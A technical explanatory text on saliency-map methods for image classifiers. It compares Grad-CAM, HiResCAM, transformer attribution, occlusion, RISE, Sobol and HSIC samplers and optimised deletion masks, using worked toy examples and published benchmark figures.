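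Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe this problem and fix it by removing the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the channels:

H_ij^c = Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A_ij^k) · A_ij^k

In the example this gives (0 × 4, 1 × 1) = (0, 1), which is correct and sums to the score. Grad-CAM can only add a scaled copy of each channel's activations to the map, with all the signs kept or all of them reversed. It therefore can't show that a channel counts for a class on the left of the image and against it on the right.

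Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer if only one fully connected layer follows. The score is then a sum of weights times activations plus a constant, and HiResCAM displays the terms of that sum. But the guarantee applies to positions in the layer's grid. An activation usually depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the square beneath it, so the evidence can lie outside the bright region.

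With global average pooling, the derivatives within a channel are all equal, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks for which this holds. Consistent with this, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) report in *Learn to Rank* that the two methods scored identically on ConvNeXt Small, a newer convolutional network that also pools its channels, in tests that remove or add pixels in order of attribution. Neither method has a guarantee for VGG-16, because it has several fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin's advice to use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM therefore matters most for networks that flatten the last grid and feed it directly into a single linear layer.

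To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that each ended in one fully connected layer without pooling. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used was exactly zero. This already follows from the proof, but the nonzero distances for Grad-CAM confirm that its averaging changes the maps of trained networks.

In their study of human perception, 42 workers compared unlabelled Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the named object, even though it misrepresented the network's calculation. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM map larger in 71% of judgements and the HiResCAM map larger in 14%. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of objects, averaging 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM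 on the modified ResNet.

The error can matter in medicine. In example chest scans, HiResCAM showed that a network had used the lungs to detect two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could have rejected the network in the mistaken belief that it used areas outside the lungs.

### Layer, resolution and sign

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and earlier layers have finer grids. On VGG-16, however, Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation became steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers, whose channels respond to local patterns that many classes share. On a 200-layer residual network, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers, but changed more where the network shrinks its grid.

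If Grad-CAM were applied to the input image itself, it would give the red, green and blue channels one weight each and add them up, which would produce a recoloured photograph. HiResCAM applied to the input is the same as gradient times input, with all of that method's noise. The last convolutional layer is the sensible default for both methods, and anyone who uses another should report it.

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14-by-14 grid. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and bilinear interpolation turns a single bright cell into a smooth blob. The blob's soft edge contains no information about the classifier. The coarse grid is worst for thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to train a segmentation program, it missed bicycles, and they attribute this to the maps' low resolution. The program also missed the clothes of two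 people, perhaps because the maps had marked only their faces. In that case the maps may have correctly shown what the classifier used, since a network can recognise a person by the face alone.

The ReLU removes evidence against the class. In the worked example, the dog lowers the cat score by 1, but the finished cat map has a 0 in that corner, the same as the empty corners. Selvaraju and colleagues defend the ReLU with the single-crop localisation test, where removing it raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. That result is a good reason to use the ReLU for drawing boxes, but a poor one for using it to explain why a network gave a class a low score.

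The Grad-CAM paper also shows negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging. The cat weights become (−0.5, 0.25) and the map after the ReLU is 0, 0 / 0, 1, which marks the dog as the region whose removal would raise the cat score. Another option is to leave out the ReLU and show both signs on a colour scale centred on zero. Many programs instead stretch the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. In the signed cat map, this changes the empty corners from 0 to one third, so they look like weak evidence for a cat.

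Rescaling also hides how strong the evidence for a class is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for that class still marked the dog. They present this as robustness to the attack, but it also shows that a map can have a bright, well-placed region for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. The map's maximum before rescaling gives some information about the strength of the evidence. When they treated a class as absent if this maximum was below a threshold, Grad-CAM correctly located the class or identified it as absent in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for a competing method.

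### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional channel maps in its main layers. It cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a token, which is a list of numbers. With 16-by-16 patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. Attention layers repeatedly mix information between the tokens, and an additional classification token collects the information used for the decision. In the standard design, the classifier takes only that token as input.

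To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, software drops the classification token, arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14-by-14 grid and treats each entry in a token's vector as a channel. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this method. After the last layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and a map weighted by them is blank. In earlier layers the gradients are not all zero, but attention has already mixed the tokens, so the token from one corner may carry information from the opposite corner.

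Applying Grad-CAM to a transformer also involves several choices that don't arise with a convolutional network. Wall and colleagues identify six places in a transformer layer where the activations can be read, and two ways to weight them, by the gradients of the patch tokens or by the gradient of the classification token. Across the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, a common medium-sized model, these choices give 144 different maps. For one photograph of a terrier, some maps marked the dog, others marked the surroundings, and a few looked almost like a negative of the dog.

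Of the 175 papers in Wall and colleagues' audit that used Grad-CAM or a related method on a transformer, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified adapting the method or cited earlier work that applied Grad-CAM to transformers. "Grad-CAM on a ViT" does not specify a map unless the paper also states the layer, the activations and the weighting, so an author who leaves these out can pick the version that looks best.

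Attention rollout is an alternative that builds the map from attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on every other. It averages these weights over the parallel heads of each layer, adds the identity matrix to account for connections that skip the layer, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The calculation doesn't use the chosen class, so the map is the same for every class. High attention also doesn't imply importance for the decision, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out.

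Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, make the calculation depend on the class. They pass relevance back from the chosen class with rules based on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, rescaled so that the total stays constant through attention layers and skip connections. For each attention layer b they then compute

Ā_b = I + mean over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

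where ∇A_b is the gradient of the class output with respect to the attention weights, R_b is their relevance, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. Multiplying these matrices across layers and reading the row of the classification token gives one number per patch.

A simpler version multiplies the gradient by the attention weight itself. Suppose the classification token gives a cat patch an attention weight of 0.3 and a dog patch 0.7. Rollout ranks the dog patch higher for both classes. If the gradients for the cat score are (2, −1), the products are (0.6, −0.7), and setting the negative product to zero gives the map (0.6, 0). If the gradients for the dog score are (−1, 2), the map is (0, 1.4). The map now depends on the class, but it omits evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM does.

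Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, use both rollout and a gradient-weighted version to compare networks that classify birds. They argue that a map without class information is still informative because each photograph has a single labelled bird. That is reasonable for checking whether a network attends to the bird or the background, but such a map would not help find the features that distinguish one species from another.

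Schinagl and colleagues compared several methods on ViT-B/16 using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They measured deletion and insertion, which are the network's average confidence as pixels are removed or restored in order of attribution. A good map has low deletion and high insertion. The figures are averages over black, average-coloured and blurred fills for the missing pixels.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per map |
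|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1857 | 0.5544 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.1666 | 0.5666 | 0.006 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.016 |

LeGrad uses the gradients of the attention weights as the map, and TIS removes sets of tokens and records the output. AHA, Schinagl and colleagues' own method, trains a separate network to produce maps by optimising these same two measures, which partly explains its good scores. Grad-CAM's last place is more informative, because LeGrad also beat it on both measures in less than half the time. Another choice of layer or weighting might improve Grad-CAM's result, but a user would have to find it.

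Grad-CAM does not show this weakness on convolutional networks. On ConvNeXt Small, it reached an insertion score of 0.6267, level with HiResCAM and ahead of every other method in the comparison, including AHA at 0.5911. AHA was better on deletion, at 0.1741 against 0.2748. Grad-CAM therefore remains a reasonable choice for convolutional networks, which it was designed for.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) changes the transformer instead of the map. In its design, attention updates only the classification token, and the patch tokens stay separate except where the network pools neighbouring ones. The class score is then a sum of contributions from the patches, which can be displayed as in CAM. With black as the fill, these built-in maps had an insertion score of 0.57 on ImageNet, against 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for rollout on the same network. The larger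 of the two models classified 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, an ordinary transformer. Six percentage points is a large loss for anyone who needs the classifier mainly for its accuracy, though Jeanneret and colleagues consider the trade reasonable.

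## Occlusion and random masks

Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM all need access to the inside of the network, but occlusion needs only its outputs. It covers part of the image and records how the output for the chosen class changes. Zeiler and Fergus described it in the same 2013 paper as the DeconvNet. They wanted to know whether a network recognises the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. The procedure has four steps:

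1. Run the intact image through the network and record the output for the chosen class.
2. Cover a square in one corner with grey and record the output again.
3. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
4. Subtract each output from the intact one, and assign the drop to the pixels under the square.

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability, so low values in their maps mark the important regions. Later descriptions, such as the one in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), use the drop in probability instead.

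The user must choose the size of the square, the step and the fill. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64-pixel square and a step of 8 pixels when they compared occlusion with their own method. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, this gives (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions in each direction, or 441 forward passes, plus one for the intact image. Halving the step to 4 pixels raises the number of positions to 1,681.

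When the step is smaller than the square, the squares overlap, so each pixel's value must combine several drops. The formula in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) divides each drop by the square's area and sums the results over all the squares that cover a pixel. In Petsiuk and colleagues' set-up, a pixel near the centre lies under 64 squares and a corner pixel lies under one. Summing the drops therefore makes the centre look important even if every square lowers the output equally, a bias that averaging them avoids.

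Zeiler and Fergus show three photographs. In the first, the probability of "pomeranian" falls sharply when the square covers the dog's face. They also record the most probable class at each position, and it changes to "tennis ball" when the square hides the face but leaves a ball visible. In the second, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responds to the text on a car, but covering the wheel lowers the class probability most. In the third, the most active channel responds to faces, but the class probability depends on a dog. The last two examples are a good reason not to explain the decision by the most active channel.

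### Patch size and redundant parts

Removing one cell at a time from the four-cell image lowers the cat score by (0, 0, 1, 0), the same numbers as in the gradient map. The ears get zero again, this time because either one alone is enough to reach the cap. Removing both lowers the score by 2.

Occlusion sometimes finds the ears when the gradient misses them. If each ear has the value 0.7, together they exceed the cap, so their gradient is zero, but removing one lowers the score by 0.6. Occlusion misses the ears completely only when they are fully redundant.

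Occlusion can also overstate the importance of parts that depend on each other. Suppose the cat score were 2·min(x1, x2) + x3, where x1 and x2 represent the two ears. Removing either ear would lower the score by 2, and the map would be (2, 2, 1, 0). Its entries sum to 5, but the full score is 3.

A larger square can cover redundant parts together, but it also blurs the map. For example, a window can slide along the four cells in a row, covering two at a time. Covering both ears lowers the cat score by 2, while covering either the second ear and the fur or the fur and the snout lowers it by 1. Averaging the drops for each cell gives (2, 1.5, 1, 1). The ears now appear on the map, but the snout gets the same value as the fur because the window never covers the snout without the fur.

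If the ears were at opposite ends of the row, no two-cell window would cover both. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène et al., 2021) gives the example of an eye and a mouth, where covering one may hardly change the prediction but covering both may change it a lot. Making maps with several sizes of square is therefore sensible. A region that affects the prediction only when large squares cover it may contain redundant evidence, or it may be too big for the small squares to hide.

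Covering two separate squares at once would solve the problem for pairs, but 441 positions form 97,020 pairs. There are too many larger groups to test them all, so later methods sample combinations at random.

### RISE

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides about half of the image at a time, in thousands of random patterns. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel i as the expected output for the class, given that the mask keeps the pixel:

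S_i = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1]

Here f is the output for the class, M is a random mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. If a pixel matters, the images that include it should have higher outputs on average. Writing the expectation as a sum over all possible masks m gives

S_i = Σ_m f(x ⊙ m) · P(M = m | M_i = 1)

The conditional probability equals P(M = m, M_i = 1) divided by P(M_i = 1). The joint probability is P(M = m) for a mask that keeps pixel i and zero for a mask that removes it, which is the same as m_i · P(M = m). Therefore

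S_i = (1 / P(M_i = 1)) Σ_m f(x ⊙ m) · m_i · P(M = m)

The number of possible masks is far too large for the full sum, so RISE draws N masks at random and uses

S_i ≈ (1 / (N · E[M_i])) Σ_n f(x ⊙ M⁽ⁿ⁾) · M_i⁽ⁿ⁾

The map is thus a weighted sum of the masks, where each mask's weight is the classifier's output for the image with that mask applied. The calculation needs no derivatives, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the forward passes are independent, so they can run in parallel.

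To make a mask, RISE draws a 7-by-7 grid and keeps each cell with probability one half. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, then cuts out a 224-by-224 window at a random position. The interpolation avoids sharp edges, and the random shift varies where the grid lines fall. Switching single pixels on and off instead would scatter fine noise over the picture, which can alter a network's output considerably, and would allow 2^50,176 possible masks for a 224-by-224 image. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by experiment.

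After interpolation, many mask values lie between 0 and 1, so RISE dims some pixels instead of removing them. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that without this step, a pixel's score would be exactly the mean output over the masks that keep that pixel. With interpolation, the score is a weighted mean, in which a mask that dims a pixel by half counts half as much for that pixel as one that leaves it unchanged.

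### Reading a RISE map

With four cells, each kept with probability one half, there are only 16 equally likely masks, so we can calculate the map exactly. At least one ear remains in three quarters of the masks, which adds 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 to the average cat score. The fur adds 0.5, so the average over all masks is 2.0.

If the mask keeps the first ear, the ears contribute their full 2 points and the fur averages 0.5, so the average score is 2.5. The second ear gives the same result. If the mask keeps the fur, the ears average 1.5 and the fur contributes 1, which also gives 2.5. Keeping the snout doesn't change the score, so its value is the overall average of 2.0. The map is (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.0).

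RISE highlights the ears because half of the masks that keep one ear remove the other. The snout doesn't contribute to the cat score, but its value in the cat map is still 2.0, the average cat score for a half-hidden image. The average dog score for such an image is 1.5, and the dog map is (1.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5). The fur therefore has a value of 2.5 for the cat and 2.0 for the dog, even though it adds 1 point to each score, so only differences within one map are meaningful.

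The numbers are easier to interpret if each cell's value is the average output with the cell kept minus the average output with it removed. For the cat score, this gives (1, 1, 1, 0), the same map as Integrated Gradients, and it uses the same forward passes as RISE.

If masks keep each cell with probability p, the difference for an ear is 2(1 − p), while the difference for the fur is always 1. At p = 0.9 each ear gets only 0.2, because the other ear is visible in about 90% of the masks. As p approaches 1, the ears' scores approach 0, as they do under occlusion. Changing p therefore changes what the map measures as well as how noisy it is.

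Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to examine two mistakes by a ResNet50. In a photograph of several sheep, the network predicted a cow as well as sheep. The sheep map marked the white animals and the cow map marked a black one. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network had seen few black sheep in training. In a photograph of two birds, the network gave "bird" a probability of 100% and "person" 39%, and most of the evidence for "person" came from the bird on the left.

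The sheep maps show which animal produced the cow prediction, though occlusion or Grad-CAM might have shown this too. The maps don't establish that colour was the reason, since the black sheep may also have differed in pose or outline. Recolouring the animal and running the network again would test this more directly.

### Sampling noise

A RISE map is an average over random masks, so its error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, and halving the noise takes four times as many. Petsiuk and colleagues report that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size. In two of their failure cases, the map highlights the important features but also falsely highlights parts of the background. They attribute these false highlights partly to the limited number of masks.

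Some of this noise arises because the formula divides by the number of masks expected to keep a pixel, rather than the number that did. Suppose the output were 2.0 for every masked image, so that no pixel mattered. With 100 masks, each pixel is kept in 50 on average, give or take about 5, so its value would typically be off by 0.2. That is a large error when the gap between an ear and the snout is only 0.5. Dividing by the actual count removes this part of the noise without any extra forward passes.

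Using more masks improves RISE maps. In *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), the highest point of the map fell on the object in 76% of single-object images with 100 masks, 85% with 1,000 and 87% with 4,000. Finding the highest point therefore takes far fewer masks than the recommended number, but the full ranking of pixels settles much more slowly. Fel and colleagues compared RISE maps for an EfficientNet, a convolutional network designed for speed, with maps from 10,000 masks. The rank correlation was 0.65 after 1,000 masks and only 0.73 after 7,000. Much of the remaining disagreement could be among background pixels whose true values are almost equal, so their order hardly matters.

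A convergence check can mislead if it compares a run with itself. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models, reports that self-correlation rose from about 0.30 with 32 masks to 1.00 with 1,024. For maps made from independent sets of masks, the average correlation was only 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. The tests covered only nine case variants, and the paper calls them preliminary. Still, comparing two maps made with different random seeds is an easy way to see which highlights are noise.

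The thousands of forward passes RISE needs have limited its use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still classes it as a research-level approach, used mainly in comparisons of explanation methods. Each pass takes more computation on very large images, such as scans of whole tissue slides.

### Three choices behind every removal method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by how they remove features, which output they record and how they summarise the results. These three choices can be combined freely. The table shows four methods and the cat map that each method's summary gives if removed cells are always set to zero.

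| Method | Removal | Output | Summary | Four-cell cat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | drop when one region is removed | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| RISE | zeros | prediction | mean when the region is kept | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.0) |
| LIME for images | default values, such as grey | prediction | coefficients of a linear model | (1, 1, 1, 0) if all masks count equally |
| SHAP | average over other possible values | prediction | Shapley value | (1, 1, 1, 0) |

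LIME divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. It removes random sets of them and fits a linear model to predict the output based on which patches remain. The model's coefficients form the map. With all 16 masks of the four-cell image weighted equally, the best linear model of the cat score is 0.5 + m1 + m2 + m3. It predicts 3.5 for the intact image, where the true score is 3, because a linear model can't represent the cap. LIME normally gives more weight to masked copies that resemble the original. Since most of those contain at least one ear, this weighting lowers the coefficients for the ears.

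A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all possible orders of adding the regions, as in the Shapley-Shubik method. In the four-cell example, whichever ear comes first adds 2 points and the other adds none, so each gets 1. The values always sum to the difference between the score with all regions and the score with none, here 3. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of regions. Four cells have 16 subsets, but a 7-by-7 grid has about 563 trillion, so programs such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Covert and colleagues favour the Shapley value among the summaries because of its theoretical properties.

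Many methods differ from occlusion in only one choice. CXPlain records the prediction loss instead of the prediction, and PredDiff averages over plausible values for the missing part instead of using zeros. The choice of output can matter as much as the choice of summary. If occlusion records the cat probability instead of the cat score, the drops in the four-cell example become (0, 0, 0, −0.38). The fur disappears from the map and the snout appears as evidence against the cat, as in the gradient of the probability.

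The framework helps explain why two maps disagree, but it doesn't account for how the regions are chosen. Occlusion with a 16-pixel square has the same entry as occlusion with a 64-pixel square, though the two can give very different maps. Anyone who reports a removal method also needs to state the region size and, for random masks, the number of masks and the keep probability.

### Faster samplers

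RISE averages the output but ignores how much it varies. Fel and colleagues make use of this variation through Sobol indices, which engineers and physicists use to find the inputs that most affect a complicated system. The first-order index of region i is the share of the output's variance that the region explains by itself. The total index also includes the variance it explains in combination with other regions:

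first-order: Var(E[f | M_i]) / Var(f)

total: E[Var(f | all regions except i)] / Var(f)

In the four-cell example with binary masks, the variance of the cat score is 1. The first-order indices are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and the total indices are (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0). Each ear's total index is higher than its first-order index because the ear's effect depends on another part of the image. The fur's two indices are equal. A single map from occlusion or RISE does not contain this information.

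For photographs, Fel and colleagues use an 11-by-11 grid with mask values anywhere between 0 and 1. They choose the masks from a sequence that covers the possible masks more evenly than random draws. Their standard setting takes 3,936 forward passes, about half as many as RISE with 8,000. In the EfficientNet test, the rank correlation between the Sobol maps and their 10,000-pass versions was 0.8 after 1,000 passes and 0.97 after 7,000.

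They also report competitive results with 492 passes, a sixteenth of what RISE uses. On ResNet50V2, however, this raised the deletion score (lower is better) from 0.121 to 0.151, compared with 0.127 for RISE. By this measure, halving RISE's computation doesn't make the map worse, but cutting it to a sixteenth does.

Variance is never negative, so the method can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Fel and colleagues recommend a signed version for photographs with several kinds of object. It takes the sign from single occlusion, removing each region once and checking whether the output falls or rises. For the ears of the four-cell cat the change is zero, so the signed version scores them zero, as single occlusion does. In a real network the change would seldom be exactly zero, but its sign would be least reliable for the redundant regions that the total index was meant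 to find.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, reduce the number of passes further with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. For each region, HSIC compares pairs of masked images. If images with similar masking of the region also tend to have similar outputs, the output depends on the region. If the region makes no difference, as with the snout and the cat score, HSIC is zero apart from sampling error. For the same order of error, a Sobol estimate needs d + 2 times as many passes, where d is the number of regions.

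The table gives Novello and colleagues' times for explaining a ResNet50 prediction on one graphics card. The numbers of passes for RISE and Sobol are those Fel and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Method | Grid | Forward passes | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 7 × 7 | 8,000 | 8.427 |
| Sobol | 11 × 11 | 3,936 | 5.254 |
| HSIC, accurate setting | 7 × 7 | 1,536 | 1.668 |
| HSIC, fast setting | 7 × 7 | 764 | 0.956 |

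The fast setting is nearly nine times as fast as RISE and slightly faster than Integrated Gradients, which took 1.024 seconds in the same test. HSIC also had lower deletion scores than RISE on all four networks, but RISE did better on insertion. Like the Sobol indices, HSIC scores have no sign.

HSIC can also measure interactions between pairs of regions without further passes. A 7-by-7 grid has 1,176 pairs. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the whiskers on the two sides of the face scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose their example pictures by hand because not every image shows a significant interaction, so it is unclear how often the interaction map is worth examining.

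*Believe The HiPe* (2021) saves passes in a simpler way, by covering large regions first and examining only the important ones in finer detail. The paper claims that its method is ten times as fast as earlier methods that use only outputs. One of its comparisons with RISE replaces the classifier with a plain sum of pixel values, in which no part can be redundant. With a real classifier, covering a region that contains one of two redundant ears might not lower the score, and the search would then never examine that region in finer detail.

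Work from 2026 searches for sets of regions. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) objects that random masks test regions in combination, but the final map usually reduces the results to one number per region. A search can instead order the regions so that restoring them one by one recovers the prediction as early as possible. The usual greedy search tries every remaining region at each step. This takes up to 1,225 forward passes for 49 regions, and the number of passes grows with the square of the number of regions. In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a search whose passes grow only linearly with the number of regions and which used the fewest passes at high faithfulness among the methods they compared.

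An ordering represents redundant evidence differently from the other summaries. Starting from an empty four-cell image, a greedy search to raise the cat score would restore one ear, which adds 2 points, and then the fur, which adds 1. These two cells give the full cat score, so the second ear ties with the irrelevant snout for last place. The ordering does not show that the classifier could have used the second ear instead of the first.

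## Optimised masks

Occlusion tries a fixed set of masks and RISE tries random ones. Someone who can compute the network's derivatives can instead search for the mask with the strongest effect. Fong and Vedaldi describe two versions of this search. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the output for a class collapse. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps this output high when everything else is removed. With m_i as the mask value of pixel i, the objectives are

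deletion: minimise λ Σ_i (1 − m_i) + f_c(m)

preservation: minimise λ Σ_i m_i − f_c(m)

Here f_c(m) is the output for class c on the masked image, and λ is the penalty for each pixel removed in the deletion game or kept in the preservation game. Mask values between 0 and 1 partly remove a pixel, which makes gradient descent possible.

### Both games on the four-cell cat

If removed cells are set to zero, the deletion game for the cat score has these best answers:

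| Cells removed | Best choice | Cat score | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | fur | 2 | 2 + λ |
| 2 | both ears | 1 | 1 + 2λ |
| 3 | both ears and fur | 0 | 3λ |

The best single cell to remove is the fur, but the best pair is the two ears. The masks are therefore not nested, and no ranking of the cells can represent both, because the top two cells of a ranking always include the top one.

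If the penalty weight λ is below 1, removing all three cat cells gives the lowest total, and if it is above 1, removing nothing does. At exactly 1, all four rows tie, so no value of λ makes the fur alone or the ears alone the single best answer.

In the preservation game, one ear and the fur are again enough for the full score of 3. Either ear works, so there are two equally good masks, and which one the search returns depends on its starting point.

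Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show a similar contrast in a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region contains only one seal, with parts of its face and whiskers, yet the classifier is more than 90% confident in "seal". The smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction is much larger. They recommend seeking one region that does well in both games. For the four-cell cat, we can score a region by the cat score inside it minus the cat score outside it. One ear and the fur give 3 − 2 = 1, because the other ear is still visible outside. Both ears and the fur give 3 − 0 = 3, so the combined game recovers all the evidence.

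Saturation also hinders gradient descent. When the search starts from the intact image, only the penalty affects the ears' mask values, and it keeps them at 1. With λ = 0.5, the search removes the fur and stops at a total of 2.5, although removing all three cat cells would give 1.5. A search that starts with every cell removed restores only the snout and reaches this lower total. Fong and Vedaldi start from the smallest central circle whose removal has 99% of the effect of blurring the whole image. This should help with saturated features, at least when they lie near the centre.

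### Masks that fool the network

Optimising 50,176 mask values independently can lower the score without removing anything a person would notice. Suppose half of the pixels have the value 0.5, the score's derivative with respect to each of them is 0.01, and removal means fading to black. A mask value of 0.98 darkens each of these pixels by 0.01 and lowers the score by 0.0001. Over 25,088 pixels, the total drop is about 2.5, but the size penalty is only as large as it would be for removing 1% of the image.

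Dabkowski and Gal show a mask of this kind that leaves a photograph of a tabby cat looking almost unchanged but stops the classifier from recognising the tabby. Fong and Vedaldi found more visible artefacts with GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another added sharp patterns to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised.

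To prevent such artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi extend the deletion objective:

minimise λ₁ Σ_i (1 − m_i) + λ₂ Σ_i ‖∇m_i‖³ + average of f_c(m) over small shifts

The middle term is a smoothness penalty that sums the cubed differences between neighbouring mask values. A single jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.01 in total. The term therefore penalises sharp patterns much more than regions with soft edges.

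Jitter provides the average over shifts. At each step, the program moves the image by zero to three pixels relative to the mask, so a pattern that works only at one exact alignment loses its effect. The program also optimises a small mask of 28 by 28 values, which it enlarges eightfold in each dimension and blurs, so it has 784 values to optimise instead of 50,176.

The standard settings are 300 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and penalty weights λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01. Removed pixels are strongly blurred. The search that produced patterns in the sky used the same learning rate and penalty weights but replaced removed pixels with a constant colour, so these weights alone don't guarantee a sensible mask.

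Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their masks depended on fine detail by simplifying the masks for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred each mask further, converted it to zeros and ones, and removed the region it marked with blur, noise or a constant colour. GoogLeNet's probability for the class fell quickly with all three. This is good evidence that the regions themselves matter, because an artefact that relied on fine detail would probably have lost its effect after this simplification.

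The penalties also limit what a mask can show. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to mark very small objects. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, argue that such penalties make a map easier to read but less faithful. That is a fair criticism if the classifier relies on thin lines or scattered texture, which a smooth mask can't isolate. But without the penalties, the search mostly finds ways to make the network fail rather than the features it uses in ordinary photographs.

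Masks can also reveal adversarial images, which contain faint noise designed to make the network choose a wrong class. Fong and Vedaldi found that the masks for such images looked abnormal, and a classifier trained to distinguish them from masks for clean images was right 93.6% of the time. Applying the masks to 5,000 adversarial images restored the network's original label in 40.64% of cases. However, blurring any part of an image weakens the fine noise there, so it is unclear how much of this recovery depends on which region the mask blurs.

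### The spoon and the truck

GoogLeNet classified one photograph as "chocolate sauce", but the deletion mask marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi tested this by blurring a box around each object. Blurring the spoon's box lowered the probability more, which confirms that the spoon matters for this photograph. They suggest this is because ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. The explanation is plausible and seemed true of the images they examined, but that check was informal and covered only some images.

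A similar check used a photograph of a truck. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, a method that passes a class signal backwards through the network, marked the rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. The optimised mask marked the upper half of the truck, and blurring a box based on it greatly lowered the probability.

If the bumper had been redundant evidence, like one of the cat's ears, removing it should have barely changed the output. The rise suggests that the bumper counted slightly against "truck", or that the blur itself raised the network's score for "truck". Either way, the prediction did not need the bumper. The same test works on a map from any method and takes only one extra forward pass per region.

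Researchers can also use masks to test a hypothesis across many photographs. Fong and Vedaldi suspected that faces mattered more than feet for recognising animals, so they compared the mask values around labelled eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs of 76 animal classes. A lower mask value means a region is more important. On average, the eyes were more important than the feet in every class, but the difference varied widely. The average mask value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

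### Extremal perturbations

The 2017 objective adds a class output, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), points out that different weights therefore give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. The paper instead fixes the area and searches for the mask of that size with the largest effect. In the four-cell cat example, fixing the area at one, two or three cells gives each row of the deletion table, including the rows that no penalty weight could select.

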